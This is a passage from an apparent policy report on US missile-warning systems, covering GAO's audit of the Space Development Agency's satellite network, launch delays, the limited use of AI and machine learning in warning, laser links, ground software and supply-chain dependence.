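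Those demonstrations fell well short of the finished system. Operators told the first tracking satellites when to start recording, the satellites recorded for ten minutes, and the raw data then took days to reach the ground. One contractor launched its satellites without the software to process data on board, and uploaded it to the first of them in March 2025, when that satellite had been in orbit for nearly two years. The agency did follow a short-range ballistic missile through its whole flight. But with Tranche 1, the first operational batch, it will try for the first time to detect a launch without telling the satellites when to record.

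### What the auditors found

GAO worked on its audit from October 2023 to January 2026. Its staff read contracts, plans and cost estimates, visited seven contractors' sites and a ground operations center, and interviewed officials at the agency and at three of the military commands that will use the data, including Strategic Command. They compared their findings with GAO's published standards for schedules, costs and product development. Most of the evidence on contracts dates from mid-2025 or earlier. The auditors accepted the Pentagon's description of the threat, so the report assesses how well the agency is building the network but contains little evidence about whether the United States needs it.

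The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $35 billion on the network through fiscal 2029, including almost $11 billion it has committed since 2020. GAO found that there is no reliable estimate of the network's lifetime cost. The Space Development Agency had expected prices to fall as it bought more satellites, but GAO saw no clear trend through the second operational batch. Later orders also show little sign of falling prices. In December 2025 the agency reported buying 72 tracking satellites for about $3.5 billion, or roughly $49 million each, compared with an average of about $47 million in the earlier contracts.

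GAO's most serious finding for the warning mission is that the agency overstated how mature its tracking satellites were. The Pentagon grades new technology on a scale from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in real missions. Satellite technology counts as mature at level 6, after a prototype has worked in a realistic environment. The agency said its tracking satellites had reached level 6 before the first operational batch began and level 7 before the second. But GAO found that three of the companies had never demonstrated a tracking satellite in low orbit and a fourth was still testing its design there. One contractor rated its own flight software at level 4 when it started work.

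The agency overrated the satellites' readiness partly because it graded each one as a single item and relied on contractors' informal assessments. The sensors, lasers and software were at different stages of development, and a single grade hid the least mature of them. The agency had also counted on commercial spacecraft that turned out to need a lot of modification.

Contractors underestimated the work as well. Raytheon agreed in February 2023 to build seven satellites for better coverage of the Indo-Pacific, then asked to end the contract later that year. It had planned for satellites that detect and track missiles, but not for all the software needed to send data to the ground almost instantly or to keep a satellite working alone after it lost its connection. The agency said that these seven satellites were an extra and that losing them did not affect its basic plan. On the ground, General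 Dynamics has to connect the separate control systems that each satellite maker supplies, and its staff compared the result to railroad tracks that don't meet.

The agency's charter describes a council where the military commands that will use the satellites help decide what each batch must do. But officials from all three commands, including the one responsible for US nuclear forces, told GAO that the council's meetings consisted of presentations about decisions the agency had already made. They didn't know how the agency ranked their requests or when it would meet them, and they worried that the network would not supply the data or coverage they needed. Some officials at the commands and other defense offices had learned about the program's progress from social media, including the agency's LinkedIn page.

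GAO made six recommendations, including a proper assessment of new technologies, a single schedule for the whole network and a ranked list of postponed features. The Pentagon agreed with five and partly agreed with the sixth, on collecting contractors' cost data, saying that the agency would keep following the existing reporting rules. Agency officials had earlier argued that separate programs allow speed and that a single schedule would undermine this. They have a point about speed, given that the average US weapon program takes about 12 years to deliver anything. But the network can't do its full job until three batches of tracking satellites, the Transport Layer and the ground system all work together, and a delay in one can hold up the rest. GAO's web page about the audit lists all six recommendations as open.

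### What has reached orbit

In the summer of 2025, the Space Development Agency was about to start launching Tranche 1. *York delivers 21 satellites for Space Development Agency launch* (Albon, 2025) described a months-long campaign to launch 126 transport satellites and 28 for warning and tracking. Two launches in September and October 2025 each carried 21 transport satellites.

Launches then stalled. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Development Agency Faces Challenges Scaling its Growing Constellation* reports that the government shutdown that autumn stopped preparations for the November launch and left only a small team to help check the satellites already in orbit. In December, Machi's *Software Readiness Issue Pushes Next SDA Launch To 2026* reported another cause, a problem with software readiness. By March 2026 the agency's acting director, Gurpartap Sandhoo, was describing the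 pause as deliberate. According to isstracker.pl's *Space Development Agency slows satellite launches to focus on on-orbit performance* (2026), the agency wanted to fix technical problems with the first 42 satellites before launching more.

Launches resumed in July 2026 with another 21 transport satellites. These support the tracking of advanced missiles by carrying data quickly, according to Space Systems Command's *U. S. Space Force successfully launches additional Tranche 1 satellites*. Another launch followed on October 10, five days late, according to Wall (2026) in *SpaceX launches 21 satellites to orbit for the US military*. The News International's *SpaceX Falcon 9 launches 21 military satellites into orbit* (2026) counts it as the fourth transport mission of Tranche 1, which brings the total to 84 of the planned 126 transport satellites. Congress might dissolve the Space Development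 Agency into the Space Force, Novelly (2026) reported in *Space Development Agency resumes key satellite launches after delays, watchdog criticisms*.

Apart from the early demonstration models, the satellites that will look for missiles appear to be still on the ground. *SDA Tranche 1 Tracking Layer A*, a page on the launch-listing site OutRocket, lists one of the five flights that will carry them for the first half of 2027. According to GAO, the agency plans to start launching the third operational batch, which would bring the Tracking Layer to full capability, in 2029. The first transport satellites will reach the end of their expected lives a year later, so further delays would leave the agency replacing old satellites before it had finished the network.

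The agency has kept buying satellites in the meantime. *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion* (Dinner, 2026) reported a new order in July for Golden Dome, the Trump administration's missile defense program, at up to $49 million per satellite, the same as in December. Aviation Week's *SDA Taps L3Harris, Sierra Space For Additional Tracking Layer Sats* describes a mix of satellites, some for warning and tracking and others for missile defense. The agency placed the order before any of its operational tracking satellites had flown.

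## What does AI do in missile warning today, and what is planned?

The case for AI in missile warning starts with the fact that crews have more data to examine but no more time to do it. More satellites and more sensitive sensors are increasing the amount of data faster than the number of analysts is growing, while missiles take as long to arrive as they did before.

US sensors detected and tracked more than 6,000 missile launches around the world in 2025, or about 16 a day, according to *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command* (Whiting, 2026), the commander's statement to the Senate. *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* (Reim) reports about 1,200 false alarms for each real launch. C4ISRNET, a defense news site, reports that Space Force personnel track thousands of potential missile incidents a month. At 500 launches a month,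 Reim's ratio would mean 600,000 false alarms, so the two reports must count different things. Reim's figure probably includes tracks that software starts and then drops before anyone looks at them.

John Stengel, a director at the defense contractor Northrop Grumman, told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. His point is sound, though his company sells software to remove them.

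Iran's attacks on Israel in 2024 showed how much work a large barrage creates for missile warning crews. On April 13, Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* describes about half a dozen people working on each track. An operator checks the missile's path and profile, a second experienced operator confirms the result, and the crew passes it to an operations center that alerts forces in danger.

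Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles in October, and the crews did better. An officer at the operations center told the magazine in *‘Even Better’* that "data is a choke point" and that a barrage left no time to follow the usual scripts. The center had shortened its reports, the crews had trained on simulated mass attacks, and the Space Force had updated the software that presents the data. Much of the improvement therefore came from training and simpler procedures, which can be used instead of AI or alongside it.

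### Rules, learned patterns and language models

People use "AI" for at least three kinds of software in nuclear command, and they fail in different ways.

Rule-based software follows instructions that people wrote. A rule might tell it to start a track if a hot spot brightens and moves at a certain speed. The same data always produce the same result, and engineers can trace how the software reached it. Missile-warning systems rely on this kind of software to identify a launch and its path, and human operators then validate the result, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025). The rules can fail in situations their writers didn't foresee.

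In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples, such as tracks labeled "missile" or "not a missile", and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit the labels. It can find patterns that nobody could write down as rules. But it may do badly on data unlike the examples, and even specialists often can't explain why it gave a particular answer.

Large language models, a form of machine learning trained on huge amounts of text, can summarize reports and answer questions in ordinary language, but can also produce false statements that read well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which reports on a workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists, found it unclear from public evidence whether the United States uses such generative AI in NC3.

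The table lists the main tasks between a sensor reading and a commander's decision, with what is publicly known about each.

| Task | What the software produces | Status in US missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a faint heat source | Positions of suspicious pixels | Conventional software in service; neural networks in research |
| Joining detections into a track | A path, with estimated position and speed | Conventional software in service; language-model agents only proposed |
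| Telling missiles from other objects | A label or a probability | Machine learning developed for SBIRS; operational use unconfirmed |
| Spotting faulty sensors | An alert about equipment or odd data | Reported for NC3 in general, without a named warning sensor |
| Fusing sources | One picture from many sensors | Rule-based fusion in service; broader AI fusion sought in 2026 |
| Summarizing for commanders | A written or visual summary | Experiments and proposals |

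### Finding and following a heat source

Detecting the launch of an intercontinental missile doesn't require AI. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026), a modeling paper, calculates that a sensor in geosynchronous orbit would receive a signal from the missile's exhaust plume about 780,000 times as strong as the sensor's own noise.

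Faint objects are harder to detect. The paper sets the alarm threshold so that noise alone crosses it once in a million measurements, which means an image with a million pixels would contain about one false detection on average. If the noise follows a bell curve, that threshold is about 4.75 times the typical noise. A source of 100 watts per steradian gives a signal 7.8 times the noise, and the sensor detects it 99.9 percent of the time. A source a tenth as bright gives a signal weaker than the noise, and the sensor almost never detects it.

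The calculation includes only sensor noise. Real images also contain clutter, which may help explain why Tracy and Wright used a far higher threshold for SBIRS, 6,000 watts per steradian. A target may fill only a few pixels, as *From Points to Targets* (2026) notes, so software cannot recognize it by shape.

Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues (2026), in *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection*, review more than 1,000 papers on the problem. One large family of methods splits the data into a background and a few targets. In a simple version, each column of a table D holds one image from a sequence. The background changes slowly, so its columns are nearly copies of one another, while the targets occupy very few entries. The software looks for a background B and targets T that

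minimize ‖B‖\* + λ‖T‖₁, with B + T = D

The first term is small when the background is repetitive, and the second is small when there are few, faint targets. λ sets the balance between them. Raising it makes the software flag fewer objects as targets, which reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more real ones. The method suits the steady view from high orbit better than the moving view from low orbit.

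About 64 percent of the methods in the review use deep neural networks, a type of machine learning with many layers of calculation. These networks can handle more varied scenes, but most need labeled examples and a lot of computing power. Bouwmans and colleagues conclude that no algorithm handles all the main difficulties, and that researchers lack a single large, realistic set of test images. High scores on existing tests are therefore weak evidence of how a network would perform in a real attack.

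Some networks are small enough to run on a satellite. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) describes models of less than one megabyte that find fires in infrared images. Wildfire detection resembles missile warning in that the software must pick out rare hot pixels quickly, but fires stay in place and aren't designed to evade detection.

In the test images used by *Beyond Motion Cues and Structural Sparsity* (2025), people can barely make out the targets even after magnifying them. An operator couldn't tell from one such image whether the software was right, and would have to judge from how the object moved over time.

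To establish how it moved, software has to decide which detections belong to the same object. It predicts where each existing track should be when the next image arrives, then gives each possible pairing of a track and a detection a cost, which is higher when they fit badly. The usual aim is the set of pairings with the lowest total cost. Here is an invented example:

| | Detection 1 | Detection 2 |
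|---|---|---|
| Track A | 1 | 2 |
| Track B | 2 | 9 |

Track A fits detection 1 best, but pairing them leaves track B with detection 2, for a total mismatch of 10. Pairing track A with detection 2 and track B with detection 1 reduces the total to 4, so the software uses those pairings.

When two missiles fly close together, either way of matching the detections to the missiles fits almost equally well, so the software may swap the two and assign one missile's launch point to the other. It can also join unrelated glints into a path that resembles a missile's.

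*A Semantic Agent Architecture for Sensor Fusion in Multi-Sensor Space Debris Tracking* (2026) uses costs of this kind and proposes adding agents built on large language models, so that matching no longer depends only on distances and measurements. The proposal is for debris, and using it on missiles would require a language model much faster and more predictable than most. Other researchers use neural networks to predict a weapon's path, as in *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025). Such a network could learn how gliders usually maneuver, but its prediction could still be wrong if the glider later made an unexpected turn.

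The Space Force is also improving its ground processing. On September 23, 2025, a warning squadron at Buckley accepted new mission data processing software for operational use, Space Operations Command announced. The software is part of FORGE, a ground system meant to handle SBIRS and the newer satellites in high, medium and low orbits. Sodders explains in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that it has to combine data from old and new sensors quickly. Replacing an old ground system can speed up warning whether or not the new one uses machine learning.

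### Telling missiles from everything else

The best-documented use of machine learning in US missile warning is Northrop's False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. The software, which Northrop trained on real data, compares each SBIRS track with profiles of known missiles, including their speed, shape and altitude. According to Reim, it removes 80 percent of the false tracks generated from the geosynchronous satellites' data. If there were 1,200 false tracks for each real launch, 240 would remain.

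Besides that percentage, we need to know how often the software rejects a real missile, because a program that rejected every track would remove all the false ones. Stengel told C4ISRNET that the software would still show doubtful tracks to an operator, who would make the decision. This is sensible, but it limits how much work the software can save. If operators still examine every doubtful track carefully, the software mainly helps them decide what to look at first.

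A new type of missile is likely to cause errors because it may not match any profile. Northrop's approach is to add new weapons to the training data as countries develop them. But someone has to observe or simulate a weapon before Northrop can add it, so the software will be least reliable the first time a new weapon appears.

Northrop planned to deliver the software in early 2025, and Reim reported that it would enter operational use that year. There appears to be no public confirmation that crews now use it.

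Other projects are at an earlier stage. *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* describes a research system that gives analysts of infrared satellite data a probability for each type of object, a filter for false data and comparisons with past tracks, rather than only a label. Inknowvation, a website that lists small-business research awards, describes a contract of about $1.5 million for algorithms that reduce the effect of harmless objects on missile-defense radars. The contractor had shown only that the approach worked on a substitute problem.

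Odd readings can also come from a failing sensor. Machine learning can alert technicians when maintenance records and live readings show patterns that preceded past breakdowns. Mishra and Reiner list this predictive maintenance among the established uses of AI in NC3, but their example is an Army laboratory's work on algorithms for difficult environments, and they don't name a missile-warning sensor that uses it. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop regarded predictive maintenance as low-risk. That seems right when the result is an extra inspection. Letting such software discard live data during an attack would be more dangerous, since a real but unusual launch might look like a fault.

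### Combining reports and explaining them

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of what is happening. A simple method gives more weight to the more precise sensor. Suppose satellites put a missile 100 km along its path, with a typical error of 4 km, and a radar puts it at 110 km, with a typical error of 2 km. Weighting each figure by one over the square of its error gives the radar four times the weight:

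(1 × 100 + 4 × 110) / 5 = 108 km

The typical error of the combined estimate is about 1.8 km, smaller than that of either sensor. The calculation assumes that the sensors are observing the same object and that their errors are independent. If they are tracking two different missiles, the combined estimate looks precise but may give a position where there is no missile.

According to the Federation of American Scientists report, the United States uses "classic", rule-based AI to fuse data from several command centers for tactical warning. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data used to stay in separate systems, so NORAD couldn't see it all together. With Pathfinder, operators can assess threats faster.

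Language models could draft the short summary of warning information that a commander needs, or search intelligence reports for anything relevant to a launch. Mishra and Reiner write that language-processing software could be, and often is, used to analyze communications in NC3, but they don't identify a system that summarizes missile warnings. The nearest public example is at Space Command, where Whiting reports that exercises have included experiments with the Maven Smart System, a digital system the command may use more widely. A summary can mislead by omission. If it doesn't mention that only one type of sensor has detected an attack, for instance, the commander may trust the warning too much.

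### The Defense Innovation Unit's request

In September 2026, the Pentagon was seeking software to do most of these tasks together. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, asked companies for proposals by September 24. DIU's call for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, describes information about space and missile threats as a problem because it is spread across many sources. Existing tools also do poorly at separating closely spaced objects and keeping their models of enemy weapons up to date.

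The software is supposed to combine radar data, satellite imagery, live video, other sensor feeds and classified intelligence reports. It has to make new data available to users within five seconds of arrival, preferably two. It must handle a normal load of 20 to 30 megabytes a minute and bursts of up to about 5 gigabytes, roughly 200 times as much. A system that worked well on a quiet day might fall behind in a large attack, so DIU favors companies that can prove their software meets the two-second goal during a burst.

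Suppose a satellite detects a launch, a radar then sees two objects close together, and an intelligence report from the day before mentions a missile unit leaving its base. The software would have to:

1. work out whether the three reports concern the same event;
2. compare the objects with its models of known weapons;
3. produce an alert that identifies the likely weapon and who launched it;
4. attach a confidence score, the reasoning and a record of where the data came from.

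An analyst could see from the record, for example, that the identification depended mostly on the intelligence report. The confidence score is useful only if it matches how often the software is right. About nine in ten alerts marked 90 percent should be correct. Developers can test this on ordinary launches but have no real nuclear attacks to test it on. DIU would like companies to be able to use synthetic data and simulations, which help only as far as the simulated attack resembles a real one.

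DIU wants the software to give operators visual displays and send data directly to automated command-and-control systems. The alerts should support work that an analyst takes part in, work that a person only supervises, and fully automated work. When the work is fully automated, an error could reach another system before anyone had read the alert.

DIU also hopes the software will find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". That aim is somewhat at odds with its demand for transparent reasoning, because an analyst who can't find a pattern may not be able to check the software's explanation of it in a few seconds. The explanation would be more useful for studying an event afterward, and the software must store several years of data for such purposes.

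The solicitation covers space and missile threats and never mentions nuclear launch decisions. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) places the project in missile defense, where operators must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors. (Peck calls the planned system open-source, but DIU asked for open standards, which let different products work together without making their code public.) Software like this could still affect nuclear warning if the military connected it to the nuclear warning chain, but DIU has announced no such plan.

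It is also only a request. Companies can demonstrate their products in an unclassified test environment, and a successful prototype could lead to a production contract without another competition. The requirements are good evidence of what the Pentagon wants and what it thinks its present tools lack, but they don't show that any company can meet them.

### How far has adoption gone?

Published accounts of AI in US nuclear systems seem to disagree. At a Federation of American Scientists workshop in February 2025, participants broadly agreed that AI was already in parts of NC3, mainly early warning and signal processing. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025), Sylvia Mishra called its integration "an unavoidable reality" in many systems that feed NC3. But Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking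 a back seat" at the Pentagon. They mention some continuing work, such as AI for NC3 cybersecurity, but say the department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

Both accounts can be true because the first is about whether AI is present and the second is about how much priority the Pentagon gives it. The workshop defined AI broadly enough to include rule-based software that has run for decades, so warning systems can contain AI without any recent push to add it.

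The workshop report is inconsistent about what kind of AI is involved. Its summary describes the AI now in use as rule-based and says the United States is "likely exploring" machine learning, but a background paper in the same report says that AI in the context of NC3 generally means machine learning. The evidence is too thin to conclude that machine learning already plays a large part in nuclear warning. The workshop was unclassified, and its participants observed that much of the US system is too old to support AI right away.

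Military leaders have become more openly enthusiastic about AI. In 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said AI was needed partly because of an overwhelming flow of sensor data. He also said that AI must never make the command's decisions, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* reported. In his 2025 statement to Congress, quoted by Mishra and Reiner, Cotton wrote that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also asked for more data scientists and described a gap that had to be bridged before nuclear systems could adopt AI.

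Space Command, which is responsible for missile warning from space, had produced its first strategy for AI and machine learning by April 2025 (Albon, 2025, *Space Command using experimentation to field high-need capabilities*). In March 2026, Whiting told the Senate that the command would "aggressively operationalize AI/ML". That promise covers a list of priorities that includes weapons in space, cyber defense and command systems, so it doesn't specifically commit the command to using machine learning in missile warning. At a 2026 conference on deterrence, Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, also named AI as part of the Pentagon's modernization effort (Salem, *STRATCOM*).

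These statements are better evidence of intentions than of equipment in use. Together with the technical record, they suggest that rule-based automation is central to US missile warning, that machine learning for sorting tracks is in use or close to it, and that language models are still experimental. Classified systems could be further along.

### Does faster analysis give leaders more time?

Cotton argued that AI could give leaders more "decision space". If the missile's flight time is fixed, the president could use any time saved on analysis to decide.

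Under Blair's launch schedule, if AI cut the warning crews' work from three minutes to one and nothing else changed, the president would have about nine minutes to deliberate instead of seven. That is a meaningful gain, but software can't save more than three minutes at this step. It doesn't help staff reach the president faster, and a president who insisted on radar confirmation would still have to wait for it.

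Much of the crews' three minutes presumably goes to people checking the data and talking to one another, so cutting the computer's share from ten seconds to two would save little time. To save a minute or more, the crews would have to check less or trust the software's checks, which would make them less likely to catch its mistakes. The workshop participants similarly worried less about AI results that people had time to validate than about results meant to support a rapid decision.

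AI might also shorten the time available for a decision. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared that quick analysis would encourage quick decisions and speed up a conflict. Faster analysis gives the president more time only if commanders don't ask for an earlier decision. According to the workshop report, the expected gains in decision time haven't been tested against other approaches, such as changes in doctrine or simpler technical upgrades. The changes that crews made between Iran's two barrages support taking those alternatives seriously, although warning troops in the Middle East is a different task from assessing a nuclear attack.

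AI could in principle gain far more time by improving strategic warning, which comes before any launch. Mishra and Reiner describe software that monitors mobile missile launchers and submarines in satellite images, and software that looks for threatening patterns in deployments and troop movements. But such software would have to infer an adversary's intent from movements that might be an exercise or a precaution. The workshop participants considered predicting an adversary's behavior one of the riskier uses of AI.

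## How does a new technology become one the system cannot do without?

A warning system depends on a technology if removing that technology would leave the system unable to meet its requirement. Such a technology is an integral enabler. If removing it would create more work for people but the system would still meet its requirement, the technology is a helpful addition. A backup makes no difference while the main equipment works but becomes essential when that equipment fails.

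Northrop's software for removing false missile tracks looks like a helpful addition, since crews could go back to sorting more tracks themselves. The E-6B aircraft is a backup when its crew stands in for a missile launch center on the ground. Infrared satellites are integral to launch under attack. Without them, the first sign of an attack would come from radar, which Bruce Blair's schedule puts at 10 to 15 minutes after launch. Assessing the warning, reaching the president and giving a briefing take another nine minutes. The president would start deliberating in the nineteenth minute at the earliest, after the seventeenth-minute deadline for a decision.

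The same satellites are not integral to a second strike by submarines, because submarines can wait until warheads have landed. Whether a technology is essential therefore depends on what the system is required to do, and governments can raise that requirement. Once the Pentagon wanted to follow gliders throughout their flight, equipment that had been good enough for ballistic missiles was no longer adequate.

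A backup can also be an integral enabler if the requirement covers reliability. The Pentagon treats missile warning as a "no-fail mission" that needs uninterrupted coverage, according to GAO. Suppose warning must work 99.9 percent of the time, and two independent systems each work 99 percent of the time. Both would fail at once 0.01 percent of the time, well within the 0.1 percent allowed. Either system alone would fail 1 percent of the time, ten times the limit.

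### How dependence builds up

Dependence on a new technology usually starts when it does something the existing system cannot. The infrared satellites of the 1970s, for example, could detect launches from submarines, which the northern radars could not because they faced the wrong way.

Once a system works, other people start to use its output. *FY27 Space Budget Hearing* (Ainsworth, 2026), a statement to Congress by the acting head of Air Force space acquisition, lists the users of FORGE, the new ground system for warning satellites. They work on missile warning, missile defense, intelligence, battlefield monitoring, and civil and environmental tasks. Anyone who wanted to switch FORGE off would have to find a substitute for its output for all these users.

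Sometimes nuclear and non-nuclear functions share hardware. In *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications*, a paper for the Atlantic Council think tank, Hays and Mineiro (2024) point out that GPS satellites carry sensors that locate nuclear explosions. Commanders would need that information to revise their plans during a nuclear war, so a navigation system has become part of NC3.

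Planners then begin to assume that the new system will work. In a 1961 letter, for example, McNamara based the US strategic posture on about 20 minutes of radar warning. In 1979, planners added launch under attack to the war plan after the infrared satellites had made it look feasible.

Once a new system is planned, the older one starts to look like a waste of money. The Air Force had closed many stations of the Distant Early Warning Line by 1963. The original plan for SBIRS included eight geosynchronous satellites, but the Pentagon canceled the last two in 2019, after work had begun on their successor. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, had called such satellites "big, fat, juicy targets" and said he would not support buying more. The first of the successors had not yet reached orbit in March 2026, more than six years after the cancellation, when Ainsworth told Congress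 that it was available for launch.

The step managers can most easily refuse is retiring the old system. GPS still works because nobody shut down its old ground control system based on the schedule for the new one. The new system has had technical trouble for over 15 years. The government formally accepted it in 2025, but tests with real satellites and antennas then found problems in every subsystem. Meanwhile, engineers had kept upgrading the old system, and Ainsworth now describes further modernization of it as "a viable option".

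The last step is losing the skills and parts needed to do the job the old way. General Dynamics, which is building the ground system for the low-orbit network, had planned to reuse a lot of existing software. That software was too outdated to meet the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules, and the estimated cost of that work rose from $743,000 to $6.8 million. Companies can also drop out of the market. One satellite maker told GAO that if it had lost the competition for the second operational batch, it would have fallen too far behind to bid again. These cases come from a new program, so they are only indirect evidence about older warning systems, but they suggest that the ability to build something can disappear within a few years of the last order.

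### Laser links between satellites

Satellites in low orbit are often out of sight of a ground station, so the new network will pass data from one to another by laser. GAO's *Laser Communications* (2025) describes how two satellites make a connection:

1. Each points its laser terminal at where the other should be.
2. Each detects the other's beam, which establishes the link.
3. Both keep their beams on target while data flow between them.

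The beam is about 1,000 times narrower than a radio beam and can carry 10 to 40 times as much data. Its narrowness makes it hard to intercept, but also lets a slight vibration break the link. Satellites that follow one another around the same orbit may have to connect only once. Satellites in different orbits approach and then separate, so they have to keep disconnecting from one satellite and connecting to another.

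The Space Development Agency told GAO that only lasers offer the speed and capacity the network needs, and that radio links would merely be "helpful". The network needs lasers partly because the agency wants it to carry raw images and other military traffic, which take far more capacity than missile tracks. A track is a short message, and radio links between satellites could probably carry tracks if the network did nothing else.

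Lasers are not yet integral to US missile warning as a whole. The SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit can send their data straight down.

GAO identified eight laser capabilities that the agency could have demonstrated with its first, experimental satellites. By December 2024, one of the four contractors had demonstrated three of them, another had demonstrated one, and the other two had demonstrated none. The first contractor to connect two of its own satellites took about 11 months to do so. By that December, the agency had awarded almost $10 billion in contracts for the next two batches of satellites, which depend on the same technology.

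Albon (2025) reported in *SDA should re-evaluate launch plans as key tech lags, watchdog says* that SpaceX and York Space Systems linked a satellite from each company in January 2025. But both companies had bought their terminals from Tesat, so the link did not show that different designs could connect. The Space Development Agency's written standard is meant to ensure that they can, and the Naval Research Laboratory tests terminals against one another on the ground. Its testers cautioned that a laboratory can't fully reproduce conditions in orbit, such as extreme swings in temperature. As of July 2025, none of the companies supplying terminals for the first operational batch had made a link in space.

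GAO recommended that the agency prove the technology before investing further. The Pentagon agreed but said the agency was already doing so, and GAO replied that the agency had lowered its target. An agency spokeswoman defended the general approach in Via Satellite's *GAO warns of tech readiness cost and schedule risks for SDA constellation* (2026), saying that accepting more risk would probably deliver working systems sooner.

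So far, the laser links support GAO's side of the argument, because the United States committed itself to a network that needs them before it had links that worked across a network. When the first 21 operational satellites launched in September 2025, the Space Development Agency said they could be useful to commanders within four to six months (Albon, 2025, *Space Development Agency launches first operational satellites*). Ten months later, *In July 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites* (Space Daily, 2026) reported that the laser links were still switched off and months behind schedule.

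### The software on the ground

A satellite's detection of a launch is useless until someone receives it. In the low-orbit network, tracks pass through each satellite maker's ground control system to a shared system from General Dynamics, which sends them to users. If the shared system failed, the satellites would keep producing tracks, but none would reach a commander.

Ground software has been an integral enabler since long before the new network. SBIRS satellites send mainly raw data, which people on the ground can't turn into a warning by hand in the minute or so available. Because the software comes with the satellites, a government can come to depend on it without deciding to.

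The agency has tended to arrange the integration of ground and space systems after contracting for the satellites. It awarded the ground contract for the first operational batch about three months after the satellite contracts, and the one for the second batch 11 months after. General Dynamics now holds 22 working groups a week to get the ground and space systems to fit together. Ground testing was unfinished when the first operational satellites launched, and a review of the ground system's readiness was still incomplete a month later. For the third batch, the agency announced in April 2025 that it had hired a separate company, for $55 million, to oversee integration.

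The agency plans two operations centers, both running the same shared system. The second center protects against a fire, a power cut or an attack at the first, but much less against a software error, which both centers would have. Similarly, a fault in FORGE could affect missile warning and missile defense at the same time. Engineers designed FORGE in modules so that they can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. This should make faults easier to repair, but a bad update could still reach every user.

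Software is the easiest part of the system to fix. Engineers who understand a problem can correct a program in hours or days, whereas nobody can currently go up and repair a warning satellite. Quick repair helps a great deal with ordinary faults but very little with a fault that first appears during an attack.

### Commercial data and scarce parts

Ainsworth told Congress that under current US policy, commercial products "must be the option of first resort" in space, and the government should buy its own special systems only if necessary. Missile warning depends on commercial companies more for some products than for others.

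Commercial data are still a helpful addition. The Space Force spent nearly $124 million on commercial space data and services between January 2023 and September 2025, according to *New Report Tracks Space Force Spending on Commercial Data* (Albon, 2026). Such purchases include images, observations from optical sensors and reports that help identify interference with navigation signals. These can add to strategic warning, but none detects a missile launch as it happens. The military relies more heavily on commercial data for weather. The Space Force buys these data from commercially owned satellites to fill what Ainsworth calls its two highest-priority gaps: describing clouds and providing weather images for military operations.

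Reliance on commercial manufacturing goes much further, because the low-orbit network uses modified commercial spacecraft and shares suppliers with private constellations. GAO's *Space Supply Chains*, published on November 17, 2026, examined this reliance in three Space Force programs: the low-orbit network, the medium-orbit warning satellites and the next-generation GPS satellites. DefenseScoop's *Space industrial base stretched thin amid low-orbit satellite constellation shift, GAO says* (2026) gives the expected costs, and EconoTimes' *GAO Calls for Coordinated Management of U.S. Military Space Supply Risks* (2026) gives more detail on the delays.

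| Program | Expected cost over five years | Delays | Parts in short supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-orbit network | $15.6 billion | First demonstration launch slipped from September 2022 to April 2023; shortages were still delaying launches in April 2026 | Laser terminals for the demonstration satellites |
| Medium-orbit warning satellites | $8.3 billion | First launch slipped from September 2026 to May 2027 | Printed circuit boards and microelectronics |

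The Pentagon expects its whole shift to large constellations of satellites to cost about $33 billion over five years. Private companies are expanding their own constellations at the same time and competing for the same semiconductors, raw materials and factory space. Yet manufacturers have been reluctant to add capacity because they don't know how much the government will buy.

GAO also found that only one company is qualified to supply the cover glass for satellites' solar arrays. If that company stopped production, satellites already in orbit would keep working, so the glass might not seem to be an integral enabler until they needed replacing. The low-orbit network depends on continued production because its satellites last only about five years. If their ages were evenly spread, a one-year halt in deliveries would leave about a fifth of them past their expected lives with no replacements.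 The same halt would leave about 7 percent of geosynchronous satellites in that position, because their expected life averages 14 years.

The Pentagon doesn't yet fully understand this dependence. In April 2026 the Air Force announced a service to monitor supply risks across its space programs, but it didn't clearly put anyone in charge. GAO recommended clear leadership, formal guidance and written agreements with the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates US spy satellites, and the Pentagon agreed. A separate study of suppliers for large constellations is due in March 2027. GAO planned to review five programs but left out two because their managers had not looked closely at their supply chains. One of the two was the Space Data Network Backbone, a planned constellation that would carry missile-tracking data.

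### From separate equipment to shared networks

Much of the older nuclear command system is analog equipment on its own circuits. That makes it slow and hard to change, but a fault in one part tends to stay there, and an intruder may need physical access to do any damage. Digital equipment can reroute data when a link fails, and engineers can update it remotely, but the connections that make this possible also give an attacker more ways in.

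In *On the Precipice*, a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) argues that the shift to digital systems adds speed and resilience but also creates new vulnerabilities, especially to cyberattack and electronic interference. It also creates network and supply-chain security problems that were different, or didn't exist, with the analog systems. Hays worries that too many organizations share responsibility for replacing the old equipment, and that nuclear safety and control could lose out to other goals, but he does not conclude that the United States should keep that equipment.

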